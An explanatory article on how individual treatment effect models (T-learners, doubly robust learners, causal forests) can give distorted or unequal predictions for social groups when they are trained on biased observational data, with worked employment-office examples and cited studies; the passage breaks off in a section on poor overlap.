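# Fairness risks when individual treatment effect models are trained on biased observational data

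## What is an individual treatment effect model, and how is it trained?

An individual treatment effect model predicts how much a particular person would gain or lose from an intervention such as a drug, a training course or an advertisement. Researchers are interested in these models because an intervention with no effect on average can still help some people and harm others. Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager (2025), in *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry*, give the example of admitting suicidal emergency patients to hospital. Many observational studies and two small experiments found no average effect on later suicidal behaviour, but a subsequent study found that admission helped one group of patients and harmed another.

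Many of these models learn from observational data, meaning records of treatments that people or institutions chose rather than ones researchers assigned at random. These records depend on who sought treatment, whom staff treated and what they recorded. Each of these can differ between men and women or between ethnic groups. The model may then predict less accurately for some groups, and decisions that rely on it can put those groups at a disadvantage.

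### Potential outcomes and the missing half of the record

Suppose an employment office has four applicants for two places on a training course, and it enrols Ana and Ben. The outcome it cares about is the number of months each applicant works in the following year. Every applicant has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the months they would work after taking the course, and Y(0), the months they would work without it. The individual treatment effect (ITE) is Y(1) minus Y(0).

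| Applicant | Y(0) | Y(1) | ITE | Enrolled | Months on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 8 | 6 | yes | 8 |
| Ben | 9 | 10 | 1 | yes | 10 |
| Carla | 3 | 3 | 0 | no | 3 |
| Dev | 5 | 9 | 4 | no | 5 |

The office's files will contain only the last two columns. They will show that Ana worked eight months, but nobody will ever learn that she would have worked two without the course. More data does not help, because every new applicant's file will also be missing one of the two outcomes.

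Comparing the two pairs does not recover the average effect either. Ana and Ben, who enrolled, worked nine months on average, and Carla and Dev worked four. The difference is five months, but the average effect across all four people is 2.75. The course added 3.5 months on average for Ana and Ben. Without it, they would still have worked 1.5 months more on average than Carla and Dev, which accounts for the rest of the difference.

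What a model can estimate is an average over similar people. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the average effect among people who share the same recorded features x, such as age, schooling and work history:

$$\tau(x) = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,]$$

The coarser group average treatment effect (GATE) is the average effect within a named group, here three months for the women (Ana and Carla) and 2.5 months for the men.

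Despite their name, ITE models estimate the CATE. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017) justify this in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*. They split the expected squared error of any estimate of a person's ITE into two parts: the spread of true effects among people with the same features, which no model can reduce, and the distance between the estimate and the CATE. The best estimate of the CATE is therefore also the best estimate of the ITE.

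The CATE can still be a poor guess at a person's ITE. Künzel and colleagues point out that the ITE is not identifiable without strong extra assumptions, meaning that no amount of data alone could determine it. Suppose that of 100 applicants with identical features, 60 would find work with the course and 50 without it, so the CATE is ten percentage points. It could be that ten of them are responders, people who find work only if they take the course, and the course harms nobody. It could also be that 50 are responders and another 40 lose a job they would otherwise have found. The office's records would look the same in both cases.

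### Predicting an effect is different from predicting a risk

Most prediction models in medicine and public administration estimate a risk. *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a score for a patient's probability of developing diabetes with an estimate of how that probability would change if the patient took an antidiabetic drug. The score identifies patients at high risk but does not show which treatment would help them.

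If the employment office ranked applicants by how little they would work without help, it would enrol Ana and Carla, and the course would add six months of work in total. If it ranked them by the course's effect, it would enrol Ana and Dev, and the course would add ten months. Predicted effects are also harder to check than predicted risks. The office can compare a risk prediction for an untreated person with what later happened to that person, but it has no recorded effect to compare with a predicted one.

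### What the data must satisfy

A is 1 for a treated person and 0 for an untreated one. The propensity π(x) is the probability that a person with features x receives the treatment. In a randomised trial, the researchers set this probability, often at 50%. In observational data, it reflects the decisions of doctors or caseworkers, and analysts have to estimate it. Under three assumptions, they can then calculate a CATE from the records.

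- Consistency: the outcome on record is the person's potential outcome under the treatment that he or she actually received. It fails if, as in an example from Sverdrup and colleagues, a patient in behavioural therapy passes on what she has learned to an untreated member of her support group.
- No hidden confounding: a confounder influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare, and the records must contain all of them. It fails if caseworkers enrol the keenest applicants, who would have found work sooner anyway, and the files have no entry for keenness.
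- Overlap: every kind of person has some chance of being treated and some chance of being untreated, so that π(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1. It fails if a hospital admits every suicidal patient with severe thought disturbance, because there is then no comparable patient who went home.

Analysts can check overlap by looking at the estimated propensities. They cannot test for hidden confounding with the same data, and Sverdrup and colleagues leave that judgement to people who know the field. Feuerriegel and colleagues warn that a hidden confounder can even give the estimated effect the wrong sign.

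When all three assumptions hold, the CATE equals μ₁(x) − μ₀(x), where μ₁(x) is the average outcome of treated people with features x and μ₀(x) is the average outcome of untreated people with the same features. Both averages can be estimated from the records, and the learners below all estimate the difference between them. Kennedy (2020), in *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, notes that his mathematical results about this difference hold whether or not the causal assumptions do. If the assumptions fail, a model can therefore estimate the difference very accurately and still be wrong about the treatment's effect.

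### How the main learners work

The T-learner ("T" for two) is the simplest. The office trains one model on past applicants who did not take the course, to predict months of work from their features, and a second model on those who did. For a new applicant it runs both models and subtracts:

$$\hat\tau(x) = \hat\mu_1(x) - \hat\mu_0(x)$$

The two models can use any prediction method. A similar approach, the S-learner, trains a single model with the treatment as an additional feature. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) points out that this model may make no use of the treatment.

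The T-learner's weakness is that each model is trained to predict one group's outcomes, and neither is trained to predict the difference. Kennedy shows the consequence in a simulation with 1,000 people and a single feature. People in the left half of the feature's range had a 10% chance of treatment, and those in the right half had a 90% chance. The treatment had no effect, so treated and untreated outcomes followed the same jagged curve. The model for treated people smoothed that curve too much on the left, where it had few cases, so subtracting one model's predictions from the other's produced effects that did not exist, even though there was no hidden confounder. Künzel and colleagues designed their X-learner for data with many untreated people and few treated ones. It estimates each person's missing outcome with the other group's model, then trains new models on the resulting differences.

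The doubly robust learner, or DR-learner, adds a correction based on the propensity. In Kennedy's version the analyst splits the data into three parts. The first part serves to estimate the propensity and the second to estimate the two outcome models. For each person in the third part the analyst computes a stand-in for the unseen effect, called a pseudo-outcome:

$$\hat\varphi = \hat\mu_1(X) - \hat\mu_0(X) + \frac{A - \hat\pi(X)}{\hat\pi(X)\,\{1 - \hat\pi(X)\}}\,\{Y - \hat\mu_A(X)\}$$

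The first two terms are the T-learner's estimate. The last bracket is the residual, which is the person's actual outcome Y minus the outcome predicted by the model for their treatment group. The fraction is a weight equal to 1/π̂ for a treated person and −1/(1 − π̂) for an untreated one, so a residual counts for more when similar people were rarely in the same group.

Applicants like Ana might have a 20% chance of enrolment, and the models might predict seven months of work with the course and four without, so the T-learner estimates an effect of three months. If Ana enrols and works eight months, her residual of one month gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and her pseudo-outcome is 3 + 5 = 8. If a similar applicant doesn't enrol and works five months, the residual of one month gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the pseudo-outcome is 3 − 1.25 = 1.75. Individual pseudo-outcomes are very noisy, so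 the last step is an ordinary regression of the pseudo-outcomes on the features, which averages out the noise and yields the CATE estimate. The analyst can then rotate the roles of the three parts of the data and average the results.

The name refers to a kind of insurance. If the outcome models are right, the residuals average out to zero and wrong weights do no harm. If the propensities are right, the weighted residuals cancel the errors of the outcome models. Kennedy's error bound puts this more exactly:

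$$E[\{\hat\tau(x) - \tau(x)\}^2] \;\lesssim\; R^*(x) + E[\{\hat\pi(x) - \pi(x)\}^2] \sum_{a=0}^{1} E[\{\hat\mu_a(x) - \mu_a(x)\}^2]$$

Here R*(x) is the error that the final regression would make if it were trained on both potential outcomes of every person, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The errors of the propensity and outcome models enter only as a product, so two moderate errors add a small one. Over 500 runs of the simulation with the jagged curve, doubly robust estimates cut the squared bias of the T-learner by a factor of about 100. The bound holds only if the estimated propensities stay away from 0 and 1. At a propensity of 1%, a treated person's residual gets a weight of 100, so a few people can determine the estimate for everyone like them. Double robustness also doesn't protect against hidden confounders, because they distort both models.

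The causal forest estimates the same quantity differently, by adapting the random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. Each tree sorts people into small groups ("leaves") by a series of yes-or-no splits. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (Athey and Wager, 2019) describes the procedure for observational data.

1. Two ordinary forests estimate m(x), the average outcome of people with features x regardless of treatment, and the propensity π(x).
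2. The analyst subtracts these from each person's outcome and treatment. What remains is how much better the person did than expected, and how far his or her treatment departed from what was usual for such people.
3. A new forest looks for splits that separate people with different effects. Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016), in *Generalized Random Forests*, score a split by the squared difference between the estimated effects on its two sides, times the product of the two sides' shares of the people. That product is 0.25 for an even split and 0.0475 when one side holds 5% of them, so the effect in a small group must differ a great deal before the forest sets the group apart.
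4. For a new person with features x, each past case i gets a weight αᵢ(x), which is larger the more often the case shares a leaf with x. The estimate is a weighted regression of the outcome remainders on the treatment remainders:

$$\hat\tau(x) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\{Y_i - \hat m(X_i)\}\{A_i - \hat\pi(X_i)\}}{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\{A_i - \hat\pi(X_i)\}^2}$$

A causal forest can produce varied predictions even where effects hardly vary. Athey and Wager applied one to simulated data on 10,391 pupils in 76 schools, based on a real study of a programme meant to convince pupils that intelligence can grow. The predicted effects differed visibly from pupil to pupil, but they found no statistically significant variation in the true effects with either of two tests.

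None of these methods is best in general. In simulations by Künzel and colleagues, none of the S-, T- and X-learners performed best throughout. Researchers cannot use real data to determine which is most accurate because they cannot observe the true CATE.

### Where such models are in use

Documented uses of these models are mostly pilots and research. Rehill and Biddle (2023) observe in *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods* that the models generally inform a human decision-maker and are seldom used to automate decisions.

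In medicine, *A five-drug class model using routinely available clinical features to optimise prescribing* (Dennis, Young and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts which of five classes of diabetes drug will lower a patient's blood sugar most. The model was trained on 100,107 occasions when patients in England started one of these drugs, and it bases its predictions on nine routine patient features, including age, sex and body mass index. It predicted that GLP-1 drugs would lower blood sugar most for 72% of drug starts in women and 9% in men, a difference that has some support in trial data. A demonstration calculator is online, but the model is still closer to research than to routine care. *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine* (Mori, Herder and colleagues, 2026), a review co-written by two of the model's developers, proposes a future randomised trial in which some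 health-care providers use the algorithm and others do not.

*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes a Swiss pilot of software that predicted how each unemployed person would fare under each available programme and suggested the best one. The pilot began in 21 employment offices in May 2005, according to J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*. A random half of the caseworkers used the software and kept full discretion over the choice of programme. Other countries were piloting or considering similar systems at the time, and *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* notes that caseworkers seem to have been hostile to them everywhere.

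Marketers call the same technique uplift modelling and use it to try to find the customers whose behaviour an offer would change. Rehill and Biddle mention its use for setting different prices or levels of service for different customers. Firms publish little about this, and the nearest well-documented case is political. Künzel and colleagues estimated how much a mailed leaflet raised each registered voter's chance of voting, and showed how a campaign could use those estimates to choose its recipients. Their research used a randomised experiment, so it avoided the problems of observational data.

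### What "biased data" means here

Three kinds of data bias matter for ITE models: a group may have too few members in the records, institutions may have treated it differently in the past, or they may have recorded its members' features or outcomes less completely or accurately. The diabetes study reports its data unusually fully, and that data has traces of all three.

Of the 4,275 patients who started a GLP-1 drug in the model's training data, 176 were Black and 273 South Asian. South Asian patients made up about 15% of all drug starts but only 6% of GLP-1 starts, which leaves the model with little evidence on how these drugs work in South Asian patients. Doctors may have had medical reasons for this difference, since patients on GLP-1 drugs were much heavier on average, so it doesn't necessarily reflect unfair prescribing. The study also excluded patients whose records lacked a needed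 measurement or the later blood-sugar result, and everyone aged 80 or over, partly because data on outcomes in that age group were limited.

The design of the model can hide such gaps. Dennis and colleagues included ethnicity as a factor that shifts predicted blood sugar by the same amount under every drug. Their model therefore predicts the same differences between drugs for two patients who differ only in ethnicity, even if the true differences vary.

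## How can unequal past treatment and record-keeping distort the predicted effects?

More records tend to reduce the errors in predicted effects that come from having few members of a group in the data. They don't reduce errors caused by unequal treatment or record-keeping, because each new record repeats the same distortion. The model's range of uncertainty then narrows around a wrong estimate, and its predictions can be wrong for one group but right for another.

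### Hidden confounding that differs by group

Suppose a training course adds 10 percentage points to everyone's chance of finding a job. The applicants come from two groups, A and B, and half of each group is motivated. Without the course, 50% of motivated applicants find work, compared with 30% of the others. The office records each applicant's group but not whether they are motivated.

In group A, a lottery gives half the applicants a place. Trained and untrained people are then equally motivated on average. Of the trained, 50% find work, and of the untrained, 40% do, so the files show the correct effect. In group B, caseworkers decide. They think motivated people will manage alone, so they train 20% of them and 80% of the others. For 1,000 applicants from group B, the results are:

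| Group B | People | Chance of a job | Find work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, motivated | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Trained, not motivated | 400 | 40% | 160 |
| Untrained, motivated | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Untrained, not motivated | 100 | 30% | 30 |

Of the 500 trained people, 220 (44%) find work, compared with 230 (46%) of the 500 untrained people. A model trained on these files will predict that the course raises the chance of finding work by 10 percentage points for group A and lowers it by 2 for group B, although it helps both groups equally.

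The difference between treated and untreated people always has two parts:

$$\text{apparent effect} = \text{average effect on the treated} + \big(\text{average } Y(0) \text{ of the treated} - \text{average } Y(0) \text{ of the untreated}\big)$$

Without the course, 34% of group B's trained members would have found work, compared with 46% of its untrained members. The apparent effect is therefore 10 + (34 − 46) = −2 points. If the caseworkers had trained 80% of the motivated and 20% of the others, the apparent effect would have been 10 + (46 − 34) = 22 points. The direction of the error depends on whom the caseworkers preferred to train, which may differ between groups.

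None of the usual learners removes this error. The propensity is 50% in both groups A and B, so an overlap check doesn't reveal the problem. The doubly robust correction doesn't help either, because it can't correct for hidden confounders. *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation Under Hidden Confounders* (2025) proposes using outcomes from a small randomised trial to correct a model trained on a large observational dataset, but this is only possible if someone has run such a trial.

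Real job-training data have produced errors of this size and larger. In 1986 Robert LaLonde took a randomised trial of an American programme, the National Supported Work demonstration, and replaced its control group with people from surveys of the general population. The trial's estimated gain in earnings was about $851 for women and $886 for men. According to *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024), the survey comparisons often gave large negative effects for both sexes, with modest standard errors, even after LaLonde adjusted for recorded differences. Some of that error may come from poor overlap, since few people in the general population resemble the trainees. LaLonde estimated average effects for women and men, not effects for individuals.

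Hidden factors can distort the predicted effect even when treated and untreated people would have fared equally well without treatment. The bracket in the formula is then zero, leaving the effect on the treated, who may gain more than other people. This happens when doctors can see who will benefit but the files don't record what they saw. *Assessing the properties of patient-specific treatment effect estimates from causal forest algorithms* (Brooks, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) simulated eleven populations of 50,000 patients each. The treatment raised a patient's chance of a cure by 0 to 50 percentage points, depending on six yes-or-no factors, and by 25 on average. The populations differed only in how much the decision-makers knew about each patient's likely gain.

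Brooks and colleagues then trained a causal forest without the two most influential factors. When decision-makers knew only the average effect, the forest's predictions were within about 1% of the truth on average. When decision-makers knew each patient's exact gain, the predictions were accurate for treated patients but 76% too high for untreated ones, whose true average gain was 17 points. Every patient passed the overlap check. When the forest had all six factors, its average predicted gain for the whole population was within 3% of the truth in every run, though it made errors for patients whom doctors almost always or almost never treated.

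Two of the simulated populations can stand for two social groups, although the simulation itself had none. In the first, doctors match the treatment to the patient, and in the second, they choose without considering how much each patient would benefit. The true effects are the same in both populations, but the model's predictions are about 25% too high on average in the first and almost exactly right in the second. The group that received more careful treatment in the past would therefore appear to benefit more.

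### Outcomes recorded unequally

An office can assign training by lottery and still measure its effect wrongly if it records the results badly. Suppose it learns who found work from a payroll register. The register's sensitivity is the probability that a person with a job appears in it as employed. Its specificity is the probability that a person without a job appears as unemployed. If the true job rate is p, the recorded rate consists of the employed people whom the register catches and the unemployed people whom it wrongly lists as employed:

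$$\text{recorded rate} = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p) = (Se + Sp - 1)\,p + (1 - Sp)$$

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive this equation for the prevalence of a disease. Applying it to trained people, whose true job rate is p₁, and to untrained people, whose rate is p₀, and subtracting makes the last term cancel out:

$$\text{measured effect} = (Se + Sp - 1)\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

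Suppose the course again adds 10 points in both groups, but members of group B more often work for small employers who do not report to the register.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 65% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Recorded job rate of the trained (true rate 50%) | 50% | 35% |
| Recorded job rate of the untrained (true rate 40%) | 41% | 29% |
| Measured effect | 9 points | 6 points |

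The course appears to help group B a third less than group A. An analyst who knew the sensitivity and specificity for each group could correct the error by dividing 9 by 0.9 and 6 by 0.6. Edwards and colleagues suspect that a lack of good information on these two figures is the biggest obstacle to such corrections. In their example, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women in East Africa tested positive for HIV. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, partly because specificity was estimated from only 32 women without HIV. Correcting an effect model requires a validation study for every group, and small groups are the least likely to have one.

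The formula also requires the register to be equally accurate for trained and untrained people. If it is, and it does better than chance, the error can shrink an effect but cannot reverse it. But if the course leads many people into self-employment, which the register doesn't cover, the register might include 65% of the jobs of trained people and 95% of the jobs of untrained people. With no false entries, the recorded rates are then 32.5% and 38%, and a gain of 10 points appears as a loss of 5.5. With the two sensitivities swapped, it appears as a gain of 21.5. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* reports the same pattern in simulations. When the records included 97.5% of cases among vaccinated people and 92.5% among unvaccinated people, the vaccine looked less protective than it was. When the two figures were swapped, it looked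 more protective than it was.

Sometimes the recorded outcome differs from the outcome that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial system that American health-care providers used to pick patients for extra help. The system predicted each patient's future health-care costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because of unequal access to care, less money was spent on Black patients than on White patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Removing this disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The finding shows how a poor stand-in distorted a risk score; the system did not predict treatment effects.

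Cost has a further defect for an effect model, because a care programme can change how much is spent on patients without changing how ill they are. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) re-analysed the case. Among patients outside the programme, cost wrongly marked 37% of those without high medical need as high-need and missed 39% of those with high need. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64% and 13%. Guerdan and colleagues consider this consistent with closer medical supervision, which leads to more spending on patients who are no sicker.

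With these error rates, the equation for the recorded rate gives the share of patients who appear to have high need as 0.37 + 0.24p outside the programme and 0.64 + 0.23p inside it. A programme that changed nobody's health would therefore appear to raise the share of high-need patients by 26 to 27 percentage points. Because patients were not assigned at random, some of the difference in error rates may reflect who enrolled rather than the effect of enrolment.

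Guerdan and colleagues also tested whether more data would help by training models on simulated records to predict people's outcomes without treatment. The model trained on the recorded outcomes without correction stopped improving by about 50,000 records. When the records missed 40% of true cases, its accuracy at 60,000 records was 51%, compared with 77% for a model trained on the true outcomes. Correcting for the errors raised accuracy to 74% when the error rates were known and 69% when they were estimated.

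In data from two real trials, one on health insurance in Oregon and one on job training, the correction worked when the error rates were supplied. When the rates had to be estimated, the results depended heavily on the assumptions. One common assumption is that at least some people are certain to have the outcome, but the highest predicted risk in the Oregon data was only about 85%.

### Missing records and unequal entry into the data

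The office may also fail to record some outcomes. Suppose it sends a follow-up letter to ask who has found work. Everyone in group A replies. All the trained people in group B reply too, because the training centre stays in touch with them. Among untrained people in group B, 80% of those with a job reply, compared with 40% of those without one. If 400 out of 1,000 untrained people in group B have jobs, the office hears from 320 people with jobs and 240 without. It therefore calculates a job rate of 320 out of 560, or 57%, when the true rate is 40%. The rate for trained people is 50%, so the course appears to lower the job rate by 7 points when it actually raises it by 10.

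Zuo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Identification and estimation of the conditional average treatment effect*, work out when such gaps do harm, for studies that measure features and treatment before the outcome. The mildest case is one in which the outcome has no influence of its own on whether it gets recorded, once features and treatment are taken into account. The analyst can then discard incomplete files and still get the right CATE, even if people withhold a feature because of its value, such as an arrest. If people without jobs reply less often than similar people with jobs, discarding incomplete files generally gives the wrong answer. Zuo and colleagues prove that the CATE is still identifiable in two situations:

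- Treatment has no further influence on who replies. This works for a yes-or-no outcome such as having a job. It generally fails for earnings, because the treatment must take at least as many values as the outcome.
- Some recorded feature has no further influence on who replies but is informative enough about the outcome. Group membership may then affect the reply rate, as long as another feature meets these conditions.

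If the reply rate can depend on everything at once, no amount of data determines the CATE. Analysts cannot tell from the files alone which case applies, so they have to know how the office collected them. Zuo and colleagues take their main example from a study of Job Corps, an American training programme, in which 7% to 21% of values are missing for several key variables, including earnings, earlier arrests and whether a person obtained a credential. Analysts often don't examine why data are missing. In a review of 130 epidemiological studies that Zuo and colleagues cite, only 34% of the studies stated any assumption about the cause.

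Gaps in the records leave less data on some people, even where the gaps are harmless in principle. *Causal machine learning for heterogeneous treatment effects* (Pryce, Diaz-Ordaz and colleagues, 2024) shows that standard learners smooth over the effects in subgroups with high drop-out, and can find differences in effect where none exist if only treated or only untreated people drop out. More records reduce that error. Treatments can also go unrecorded, though nearly all CATE methods assume complete data. *Learning Who to Treat When Treatment is Missing* (2026) cites a tuberculosis study in Uganda that lacked data on many participants' alcohol use, the exposure whose effect it was meant to estimate.

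Analysts often fill in missing features with estimates, a step called imputation. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) studies how this affects different groups of patients and describes three reasons why a test result may be missing more often for one group. Its members may have less access to care, the guidelines on whom to test may reflect another group's symptoms, or doctors may record a result only when they expect it to be abnormal.

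In one study, researchers tried four ways of filling gaps in the records of 36,296 intensive-care patients, and used each version to predict who would die within a week. Two of the methods estimate a missing value from the patient's other values, and one of these also uses the patient's group. The models built with these two methods were almost equally accurate overall. They gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived 74.2% of the time without group membership and 73.8% of the time with it. But if a hospital gave extra care to the 30% of patients at highest predicted risk, the method that used group membership would halve the priority given to Black patients and double the gap between Black and other patients in how often the model overlooked people who went on to die. The same method gave the smallest gap between women and men. No method was best for every group or every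 cause of missing data.

Jeanselme and colleagues predicted risk and did not estimate treatment effects. The danger is probably greater for effect models, because the missing feature may be a confounder. If doctors chose a treatment based on a test result, filling in missing results inaccurately leaves some of the confounding in place, and more of it in the group with more missing results.

Some people never enter the data. A bank, for example, learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, study what happens when analysts make a model fair on such data and then apply it to everyone. They consider a fairness rule called equal opportunity, which requires that, among people who would repay, the same share of each group gets a loan. An analyst can satisfy it by giving each group its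 own minimum credit score.

Suppose that the scores of creditworthy applicants are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. In the past, the bank approved members of group A with scores above 0.2 and members of group B only with scores above 0.6. An analyst wants to approve 75% of creditworthy people in each group but has data only on past borrowers. In that data, the cutoffs that meet the target are 0.4 for group A and 0.7 for group B. Applied to all creditworthy applicants, these cutoffs approve 60% of group A and 30% of group B.

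Kallus and Zhou prove a general version of this. Suppose the old policy gave one group more benefit of the doubt and held the other to a higher standard, so that deserving members of the first group have lower scores in the data than in the whole population, and those of the second have higher scores. Then every rule that is fair on the data is at least as harsh on the second group as on the first in the whole population, and some rules are strictly harsher. If deserving members of both groups have higher scores in the data than in the population, as in the bank example, a rule that is fair on the data still disadvantages the group with the larger gap, provided that its gap is larger throughout the range of scores where the thresholds lie.

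The study applied this to New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and searched pedestrians. It trained a model on records of stops to predict whether a search for a weapon would find nothing, and set thresholds so that the model would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. To estimate what would happen across the city, it gave more weight to stops of people whose race and precinct were rarer in the police data than in the census.

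| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, police data | Same, estimated for the city |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

The city figures rest on the assumption that race and precinct account for the main biases in whom the police stopped. If officers also stopped people for reasons missing from the records, the true gaps could be larger or smaller.

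In the theory, unfairness can arise even when the individual scores are correct, because the people in the data do not represent their group. The same can happen with an effect model. If who enters the records depends only on recorded features, the CATE remains correct, but a group's average effect in the records (its GATE) can differ from its average in the population. If it also depends on something unrecorded that influences the effect, the CATE is wrong as well.

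### Leaving out the protected attribute

People often respond to these problems by removing the protected attribute, which is the characteristic, such as race, sex or age, used to compare groups for fairness. The model then cannot predict different effects for two people who differ only in that attribute. Whether this helps depends on how the distortion arose. The table shows how removing the attribute affects training in three situations, each with two groups of equal size and no other recorded features.

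| Situation | True effect | Predicted with group on file | Predicted without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers in group B favour the unmotivated, as above | 10 in both groups | A: 10, B: −2 | 4 for everyone |
| Group A finds work more easily (50% against 30% untrained), and the office trains 20% of A and 80% of B | 10 in both groups | A: 10, B: 10 | −2 for everyone |
| A lottery decides, and the course suits group A better | A: 10, B: 2 | A: 10, B: 2 | 6 for everyone |

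In the first situation, removing the attribute hides the distortion. The prediction for group B improves from −2 to 4, but the prediction for group A falls from the correct figure to the same 4. An auditor comparing the two groups' predictions would find nothing wrong. If the files also contained postcodes and the groups lived in different areas, the model could partly infer each person's group, and the gap between the predictions would return.

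In the second situation, removing group membership creates an error where there was none. Group membership influences both who gets training and who finds work, so it is a confounder, and removing it makes it a hidden one. The resulting error is calculated the same way as the error from motivation in group B. This situation is likely when institutions have treated people differently by group. In the third situation, removing group membership makes the model miss a real difference between the groups and overstate the course's effect on group B.

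Keeping the group attribute in a model does not guarantee correct predictions either. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) finds that, even when a model is trained on randomised experiments, the average of its predicted effects for a group can differ from the group's measured effect. Adding a group indicator, training a separate model for each group or collecting more data did not necessarily remove the discrepancy.

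*Fairness through Causal Awareness* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2019) models the protected attribute as a confounder that can influence a person's recorded features, treatment and outcome, rather than just keeping it as one feature among many. The model also tries to account for hidden confounders by treating the recorded features as noisy proxies for an unseen variable Z. One neural network infers Z from the features. Others predict the treatment from Z and the protected attribute, and the outcome from Z, the attribute and the treatment, with a separate branch for each combination of attribute and treatment. To predict an effect, the analyst infers a person's Z and compares the predicted outcomes with and without treatment.

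Madras and colleagues used partly simulated data so that they would know the true effects. They took families' real features from a randomised trial that offered child care and home visits to premature babies of low birth weight, then simulated treatments and outcomes that depended on the mother's race (white or non-white). They concealed the baby's birth weight to create a hidden confounder. To make the task harder, they then removed the best proxies for birth weight, first the baby's head size and then also the number of weeks it was born early. They compared their model with ordinary neural networks and with an older model that infers hidden confounders but treats race like any other feature.

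| | Older model | Model with race as a confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the treatment effect, all proxies kept | 3.80 | 3.81 |
| Same, two best proxies removed | 5.46 | 5.39 |
| Gap between groups in how often the model picks the better treatment, all proxies kept | 3.3 points | 3.0 points |
| Same, two best proxies removed | 5.1 points | 4.7 points |

The ordinary networks estimated the treatment effect less accurately, with errors of about 4.5 when all proxies were available. Treating race as a confounder made almost no difference to that error. It helped more with a separate task, estimating how race itself affected the outcome, and it slightly narrowed the gap between the groups. Having good proxies mattered far more than the choice between the two models. These results come from one simulated design, in which the older model also had data on race, so the experiment does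 not show the effect of leaving race out.

The model also depends on recovering Z, which Madras and colleagues acknowledge requires at least some proxy for every hidden confounder. If any confounder lacks a proxy, the effect is not identifiable and the estimates may be wrong. They add that analysts might draw unfair conclusions without knowing a proxy was missing.

Critics doubt the approach works reliably even with proxies. It builds on an earlier method, the causal effect variational autoencoder, whose supporting theorem assumes the model has already recovered the hidden confounder. *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (2021) objects that recovering the confounder is the difficult part, and reports that the method failed to do so robustly on fairly simple simulated data. *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation* (2021) points out that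 the method's inventors left open whether it would find the correct effect given unlimited data. Mathematicians have since proved that some related models can recover hidden variables under suitable assumptions, but *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) still describes identifiability as a central challenge.

In group B's training records, the job rate is 44% among the trained and 46% among the untrained. Two models fit these figures exactly. In one, the course does slight harm and motivation plays no part. In the other, the course raises the job rate by 10 percentage points, but caseworkers favour the unmotivated. To choose between them, the office would need some record of motivation, or a lottery in group B as well.

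## Why are predictions less accurate for groups with little data?

Suppose the employment office assigns training places by lottery in both groups, so that motivation no longer influences who gets a place, and records every outcome correctly. Its predictions can still be much less accurate for group B if its files contain few people from that group, or few people from that group who received training.

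### Sampling error within a group

Say the office trained 450 people from group A and left 450 untrained, while in group B it trained 10 and left 90 untrained. The outcome is whether a person finds work. About half of them do, so the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, has a standard deviation of 0.5. The office estimates the effect in each group by subtracting the job rate of the untrained from that of the trained. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in such an estimate, depends on the number of trained people n₁ and untrained people n₀:

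$$SE = 0.5\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}}$$

The standard error of the estimated effect is 3.3 percentage points for group A and 16.7 for group B. If the course adds 10 points in both groups, the estimate will come out negative by chance in about one in 700 such studies for group A and in more than a quarter of them for group B.

Group B's small size accounts for only part of the difference. If the office had trained 50 of its 100 members, the standard error would be 10 points instead of 16.7. Adding 900 untrained people to group B's files would reduce it only to 15.9 points, whereas adding ten trained people would reduce it to 12.4. A group can therefore look well represented in a dataset and still have too few treated members, as happened with South Asian patients and GLP-1 drugs in the diabetes study.

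These figures are for a group's average effect, but an ITE model also estimates how effects differ within the group. If the office divides each group into four equal categories by age and sex, the standard errors double, to about 7 points in group A and 33 in group B. Models avoid errors this large by using data from other kinds of people, which can introduce other errors.

### Poor overlap within a group

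In observational data, the few treated members of a group are often unlike the rest of the group. Suppose all ten trained people in group B are under 30, but half the group is older. The data then contain no evidence of how the course affects older members of group B. Johansson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes*, give an extreme case in which everyone over 30 receives a treatment and nobody under 30 does. If age affects the outcome, even unlimited data of this kind may not reveal the treatment's effect.

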